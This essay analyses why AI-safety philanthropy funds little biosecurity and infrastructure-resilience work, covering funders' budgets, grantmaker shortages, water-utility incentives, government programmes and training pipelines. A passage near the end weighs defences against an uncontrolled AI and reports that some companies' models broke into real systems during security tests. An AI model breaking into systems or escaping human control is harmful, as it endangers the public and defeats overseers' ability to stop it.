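Coefficient Giving probably provides well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. Because of its public position, Coefficient Giving does not fund whole groups of projects, which may find no other funder. With so few funders, one organisation's priorities can determine the size of an area.

Coefficient's spending fits this explanation. Its biosecurity grants were about 18 per cent of its AI commitments in 2024 and about 19 per cent in 2025. The 2026 figure is 15 per cent, but it compares biosecurity grants up to September with a full year of AI commitments. Both budgets have grown five- or sixfold since 2024. If biosecurity had a much worse shortage of good people than AI safety, the ratio should have fallen as the budgets grew. The steady ratio looks more like a choice about how to divide the budget, though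 equally bad shortages in both fields would also produce it.

In spring 2026 Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team invited anyone, including people working alone, to submit an idea in no more than 500 words by 11 May. The team wanted to fund protective equipment and air filters, safeguards such as DNA screening, policy work, and programmes that bring people into the field. Some of this, such as software that detects misuse of AI models, falls outside resilience work. The team expected to award more than $100 million during the year and had awarded more than $150 million by September.

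The team exceeded its minimum forecast by half with months left, which it probably couldn't have done without finding good projects. But a few very large grants could account for the excess, so we can't tell from the total how many projects got money. The team had also noticed that people with exciting proposals often wait too long to ask for funding, so some projects may have gone without money that was available.

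### What the OpenAI Foundation has funded

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, is now a potential rival to Coefficient. Its stake was worth about $130 billion in March, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The Foundation gave away about $7.6 million in 2024 and planned to invest at least $1 billion in 2026 across several programmes, including health research and jobs. Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who leads the resilience programme, wrote in mid-2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants after a few months of work.

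The programme covers biological defence, cyber defence, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Biological and cyber defence are resilience work as defined here, and model safety is not. Research on young people might help schools and families cope with AI, but it has little to do with the missing occupations. The Foundation does not seem to have published how the money is divided among the four areas. If each got the same amount, biological and cyber defence would together receive about $65 million.

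The programme's only public grant so far appears to be $17.2 million to SecureBio for its early-warning system. For comparison, in November 2024 Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended $4 million over three years for SecureBio as a whole, according to *SecureBio — General Support*. Over the next year SecureBio plans to cut the time between taking a sample and getting a usable result from 14 days to three, and to collect nasal swabs in three more cities.

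SecureBio will also sequence more genetic material. Its laboratory could already process more than 80 samples a week, but it was handling far fewer because of the cost of flow cells (the disposable parts in which a sequencing machine reads DNA) and other supplies. Money was clearly the limit here, since more of it would have raised output at once. Most of the speed improvement will come from faster transport, automated sample preparation and better data processing. SecureBio describes this as operations and integration work more than new research, so the grant creates work for people whom few fellowships train.

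The OpenAI Foundation's health programme has been quicker to name recipients. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in grants to universities and nonprofits on 15 September, with examples of what they would do. That is nearly the same amount as the resilience programme was finalising in mid-2026. On 1 October, the Foundation's home page still presented Zaremba's mid-year statement as the latest news on resilience.

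A shortage of organisations ready to take large resilience grants would produce this difference, since health funders can choose from hundreds of universities. But the health programme also has an experienced head, Jacob Trefethen, who used to be a managing director at Coefficient Giving. Biosecurity groups may also prefer not to publicise what they are building. Some grants also take a long time to agree. The conversations that led to SecureBio's grant began in May 2025, and SecureBio still had no answer in April 2026, after months of encouraging signals.

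OpenAI, the company, also pays for resilience work beyond its $1 billion for cyber defence. It led a $15 million funding round for Red Queen Bio, a start-up working on defences against AI-enabled biological weapons (The Star, *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons*, 2025). In August it announced grants to 14 outside projects on economic opportunity and resilience (OpenAI, *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). One grant will pay the Nuclear Threat Initiative to set up an international system for sharing warnings about AI-related biological threats (Scientific American, *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*).

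| Who pays | Amount | Purpose | Resilience work? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | more than $130 million being finalised | Biological and cyber defence, model safety, young people | Partly |
| OpenAI Foundation | $17.2 million | SecureBio's early-warning system | Yes |
| OpenAI | $1 billion, largely in kind | Cyber defence of essential services | Yes |
| OpenAI and other investors | $15 million | Red Queen Bio | Yes |
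| OpenAI | – | 14 outside projects | Partly |

Adding these rows together would be a mistake, because the SecureBio grant may be part of the $130 million and an investor in a start-up hopes to get the money back.

### Too few people to give the money away

Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient grantmaker now at another funder, the Astralis Foundation, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world work as grantmakers in AI safety. He thinks they are so busy that they leave promising opportunities unfunded. Jake Mendel of Coefficient has written that when its team isn't doing something people wish it would, it is often because nobody has had time to think about it.

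The large funders together expect to spend about $1.85 billion on AI safety this year, or $31 million to $62 million per grantmaker. If a grantmaker could investigate 25 proposals a year, a number invented for illustration, their grants would have to average $1.2 million to $2.5 million to spend that much, even if they approved every proposal. A $150,000 pilot at a rural water company might take just as long to investigate as a $15 million research centre. Anyone with a growing budget and fixed working hours therefore faces pressure to make larger grants, which would tend to hurt areas whose projects are small or haven't begun.

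A shortage of grantmakers should hold back model safety as much as resilience, but it could reduce resilience's share if grantmakers know more about AI models than about hospitals or water systems. They might then assess a proposal for testing models in an afternoon but need weeks of advice to assess a new respirator. Funders also tend to hire young people who share the field's aims over experienced outsiders, according to a grantmaker quoted in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. That grantmaker thought experience was less closely tied to good grantmaking than agreement with the field's aims and a willingness to act. Nobody seems to have compared how long funders take to assess different kinds of proposal, so the idea that the shortage hurts resilience more remains a plausible guess.

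The number of grantmakers is also growing. Longview Philanthropy went from four to ten in a year, and Coefficient's technical AI safety team tripled.

The OpenAI Foundation is also hiring. In its August appeal for applicants, it described its resources as substantial and its team as still small, and listed more than 20 roles. It advertised a post of *Chief of Staff, AI Resilience* at $244,000 to $336,000 a year, with a deadline of 28 August. A second advert for the post moved the deadline to 30 September and offered hybrid work instead of requiring office attendance. By November the foundation no longer listed the post. It still listed a model-safety grantmaker, whose advertised deadline had also been 30 September, as well as a director of biological partnerships, a programme director for AI verification, and two senior posts in grant administration.

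A post can stay open for two months in any new organisation, and the adverts don't show how many good candidates applied. Still, one would expect vacancies like these at a foundation with more money than its staff can distribute.

The vacancies call for a mix of backgrounds. The OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* post is for someone with at least three years in AI safety, which a former MATS fellow might well have. Its *Program Officer, AI Resources* post is for a generalist who would help grantees get computing power and access to AI models. Its *Program Director, Formal Methods* post is for someone with the equivalent of five to ten years or more in formal methods, the use of mathematical proof to show that software behaves as intended. The director would fund and coordinate projects that rule out whole classes of software flaws, for a salary of $300,000 to $370,000.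 There is a shortage of people, but only the formal methods post, and perhaps the one in biological partnerships, clearly calls for a specialist whom AI safety doesn't train.

### Organisations that can't grow

More grantmakers would not help if there were nobody to fund. The model-safety grantmaker's duties include working out which organisations should exist and finding people to found them. An existing organisation may have no one to run a bigger team. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that experienced heads of operations are especially scarce and that hiring one may let an organisation take on several more researchers. If a researcher steps in for a departing leader, outsiders may never learn that the organisation failed to find a manager.

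Founders also need credibility with incubators and funders, which people in AI safety mostly earn through research. An emergency manager with a good plan for hospitals may therefore seem riskier to back than a former research fellow with a vague one. Even so, the review found no solid evidence that AI safety has too few founders, and no incubator that had reported a shortage. It suggested that there might be enough potential founders but too little support for them.

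SecureBio's growth suggests that an established organisation can use much more money when it has a clear plan. SecureBio may not be typical, because it had already built its laboratory, and the new grant partly pays to use capacity that was idle. Two people who want to start a stockpile of respirators would have to find a warehouse and an experienced buyer before they could spend close to $17 million well.

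These difficulties occur throughout AI safety, so they explain the small share of resilience work only to the extent that resilience organisations are younger or rarer than those that study models.

### Utilities that don't buy protection

Resilience work can also stall because the institutions it is meant to protect have little money or reason to cooperate. New Hampshire Bulletin's *Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for NH’s water suppliers* (2026) gives an example from Concord. Remote and automated controls let the city's water treatment plant run with less than half the staff it would need offline, according to plant superintendent Jackson Keane. The controls save the city wages but give attackers more ways in. Joshua Corman, who runs a nonprofit that helps utilities prepare for cyberattacks, says water companies across the country adopted remote control without investing in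 security to match.

A utility may have sound financial reasons to turn down security work. Suppose a town has a 1 per cent chance each year of an attack that would do $10 million of damage. The utility would pay $2 million of that, and households, businesses and the local hospital would bear the rest. A security contract that prevented the attack for $50,000 a year would save the town as a whole an average of $100,000 a year, but only $20,000 of that would go to the utility, so a manager considering only the utility's finances would refuse it. A law, a subsidy or a condition of insurance could give the utility a reason to buy the contract, but training another engineer would not change the manager's calculation.

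Staff time is short as well. Small utilities usually have one to three technical employees who each do several jobs, according to Philip Stupak, a former White House cyber official now at ISC2. He spoke at a conference covered in MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026). Participants wanted money for continuing training, security staff that several utilities could share, and incentives for data-centre companies to help protect the local water supplies they depend on.

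A free service shows how much of the problem is cost. The Water Watch Center, run by the National Rural Water Association with DEF CON Franklin, offers small utilities round-the-clock monitoring and help after an attack. Nearly 100 utilities in 26 states contacted it between August and late November, according to Industrial Cyber Brief's *Nearly 100 small water utilities seek free cybersecurity monitoring* (2026). The United States has about 45,500 small or rural community water systems, so roughly one in 450 has done so.

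The limited interest in a free service, especially after the attacks in July, suggests that cost isn't the only obstacle. But the service is only a few months old and, like the volunteer scheme, depends on managers knowing about it and trusting outsiders. The centre may also be unable to take many more clients yet, because it has only begun to monitor its first systems. Demand does seem to have grown, though, since DEF CON Franklin's volunteers reached only a handful of utilities in their first year.

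Geller's *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems* (2026) reports that DEF CON Franklin was looking for philanthropic grants to buy services from security companies. Paying for specialists in this way weakens the mismatch hypothesis more for monitoring, which a company can do remotely, than for on-site repairs. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) points out that many operators also need workers who understand the physical systems they are defending.

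### Whose job is it?

DEF CON Franklin's founder told Geller that the federal government would ultimately have to step in. Many people would go further and argue that protecting water and public health was never a job for AI safety charities, because governments can tax and regulate, and owners control the equipment. On this view, the portfolio is small because the work belongs to governments and owners, and the portfolio may not need to grow.

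Governments took on more of the work in 2026. In August the White House and the governor of Texas launched Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot that gives water utilities in Texas free help from companies such as Microsoft, Google and the industrial security specialist Dragos. Infosecurity Magazine's *White House Launches Pilot Program in Texas to Protect Water Infrastructure* (2026) reports that other states may follow. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Part of the lab's job is to find new medicines and stop AI from helping anyone build a weapon, so not all of the money is for resilience.

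But governments don't always do what they are responsible for. The US government cut staff at both CISA and the CDC before it launched the Texas pilot, and a six-month pilot in one state doesn't help most of the country's utilities. Philanthropy can also help governments decide how to spend their much larger budgets. SecureBio hopes to use its new grant to show public funders what a national early-warning system would cost and how well it would work. It expects a full system to require much more money than a charity has given it.

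Other people hold AI companies responsible. When SecureBio staff first heard in 2025 that someone at OpenAI wanted to discuss defences against pandemics, their main response was that OpenAI could start by not making models that might help cause one. The project leader thought this was fair in many ways, but expected other companies to build such models even if OpenAI stopped. The leader also worried that stronger defences might give AI companies an excuse to relax their safeguards or resist regulation, but judged that the grant would do more good than harm, because it covers only one of several routes to a biological disaster and companies have other reasons to keep their safeguards.

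This concern could keep some people in AI safety away from resilience work, or at least from OpenAI's money. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it places in its own highest category of cyber risk, on the same day it announced its $1 billion for cyber defence, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. Someone who thinks the company should not have released the model may not want to help it provide defences against that risk.

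### Would resilience help against an AI out of control?

A more basic reason AI safety might put models first is that many people entered the field because they feared humans would lose control of a very capable AI system. If such a system could outthink everyone defending against it, better passwords and a stockpile of respirators might do little good. Zaremba recalls that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving technical alignment. He still considers alignment critical, but now regards it as "only one part of the puzzle".

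How much this matters depends on which risk a person thinks is larger. Suppose resilience work could halve the risk from people who misuse AI but cut the risk from uncontrolled AI by only 5 per cent. Someone who thinks uncontrolled AI makes up 80 per cent of the danger, and misuse the rest, would expect resilience work to remove 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 5 = 14 per cent of the total. Someone who thinks uncontrolled AI makes up 20 per cent would expect a reduction of 41 per cent. The two could agree about what respirators and software repairs achieve and still give them very different shares of a budget.

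The 5 per cent might be too low. An AI system needs some means of doing harm, such as a pathogen or a cyberattack, and Coefficient Giving warns in its call for proposals that increasingly capable systems may themselves use biotechnology to do harm. A respirator protects its wearer whether a person or an AI released the pathogen. There are already mild examples in cybersecurity. SecureBio notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed within about a month that their models had broken into other companies' real systems during security tests. Stronger defences would have made those break-ins harder. Against a far more capable AI, the same defences might only delay an attack, which is useful if people can use the delay to shut the system down.

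Of the explanations so far, only this one and a dominant funder's priorities directly predict a small share for resilience. They may be the same explanation, since a funder most worried about losing control would spend most of its money on models. But not all funders can have a low opinion of resilience, or Coefficient would not have increased its biosecurity grants fivefold.

### Are people biosecurity's main constraint?

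Many people in biosecurity think that funding is now available and that a shortage of people now limits the field. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* says this directly. Its author works on the groups team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports student and local groups, and has helped launch several mentored research programmes. Coefficient's capacity-building staff, Kairos and Constellation, and Renaissance Philanthropy also describe a shortage of people, and all of them fund or run programmes to train or recruit more.

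Agreement among people who run talent programmes that people are the main constraint is less informative than it looks, because those who thought the constraint was flow cells would be working on something else. They may still be right, since the programmes give their staff a close view of who is missing. Funders also tend to notice the lack of whatever they can't supply themselves. Coefficient has money and reports too few people to spend it. SecureBio, which had a laboratory, reported too little money to run it.

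The spending figures suggest that the claim is too broad. Coefficient could hardly have more than doubled its grants in a year if a shortage of people had been the main constraint everywhere in biosecurity, unless it was paying more for the same work. The claim fits particular posts better. SecureBio wanted more applicants for its software job even while a shortage of supplies was limiting its laboratory, so a lack of people and a lack of money were holding back different parts of the same project. The ten projects on Coefficient's list still needed leaders, but that is a shortage of generalists and founders more than of the missing specialists.

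### Do pipelines follow the money?

The mismatch hypothesis assumes that training shapes the portfolio, but the causation could easily run the other way. Fellowships need sponsors, and sponsors pay for training in the work they already value. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, gives outsiders stipends and access to OpenAI's models for research on subjects such as robustness and privacy (Waters, 2026, *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research*). Coefficient offers funding for fellowships in its biosecurity call, and its biosecurity team backed Pivotal's biodefence fellowship.

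The timing fits the funding explanation. Coefficient's biosecurity grants more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. SPAR then added biosecurity projects in spring 2026, Pivotal's fellowship began in August, and MATS launched its biosecurity track in the autumn. This isn't conclusive, because growing alarm about AI and biology could have prompted both the grants and the training, and the Johns Hopkins fellowship was running long before the grants grew.

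Programmes also depend on mentors, who mostly come from organisations that are already funded. According to *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, a lack of mentors limits training programmes more than anything else. This could keep resilience small even if nobody is biased against it. Suppose that each year one person in five in a field mentors two fellows, and half of those fellows find jobs there. The 160 people who work full-time on existential biological risk would train 64 fellows and gain 32 colleagues. The 1,100 people in AI safety would train 440 and gain 220. Both fields would grow by 20 per cent a year, so biosecurity would stay about a seventh the size of AI safety.

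A small portfolio can produce a talent mismatch, which then helps keep the portfolio small. With few resilience organisations, there are few resilience mentors, so most fellows learn to study AI models. Some later start organisations or become grantmakers, and they are likely to favour the problems they know. Funders then receive few good proposals for resilience work and may conclude that there is little to fund. If this is right, whether money or talent came first matters less than where the cycle is easiest to break.

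One way is to hire experienced people from outside. If biosecurity in the example also recruited 40 specialists a year from public health and industry, it would grow by 45 per cent in the first year, and the recruits could start mentoring almost at once. The fellowships would not have to change, but employers would need money for salaries and a willingness to hire people without AI safety context.

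The federal job cuts came close to testing whether a supply of specialists is enough by itself. Several thousand people left the CDC and CISA in 2025 and 2026, and if a lack of specialists had been the binding constraint, resilience organisations should have hired some of them and grown. But funding for resilience rose in the same period, which makes the effect of the extra specialists hard to isolate, and nobody appears to have tracked where those people went. A survey asking former CDC and CISA staff whether they had looked for resilience jobs, and what happened if they did, would be cheap and more informative about the mismatch than another count of fellowships.

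### Different limits in cyber and biological defence

In cyber defence, money and tools, such as OpenAI's $1 billion, are arriving faster than small institutions can use them. A funder can buy monitoring from companies that already employ security engineers. The scarce inputs are operators' time, managers' consent, and people who know how a particular plant works. Spending $1 million on contractors' visits to water utilities would probably achieve more than spending it on another research fellowship, provided the utilities agreed to the visits.

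Biological defence has fewer natural customers. A water company loses money when its pumps stop, but no single company bears most of the cost of a pandemic, so none has much reason to pay for an early warning that benefits everyone. Philanthropists and governments therefore have to pay for most biological defence, which makes funding more decisive. The SecureBio grant shows how quickly money can raise an existing team's output. Several of Coefficient's ten projects have no team, and for those a capable founder may be harder to find than the money.

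Stockpiles and DNA screening also depend on decisions that nonprofits can't make. More specialists would make both work better, but only governments can require hospitals to prepare or every DNA company to check its orders.
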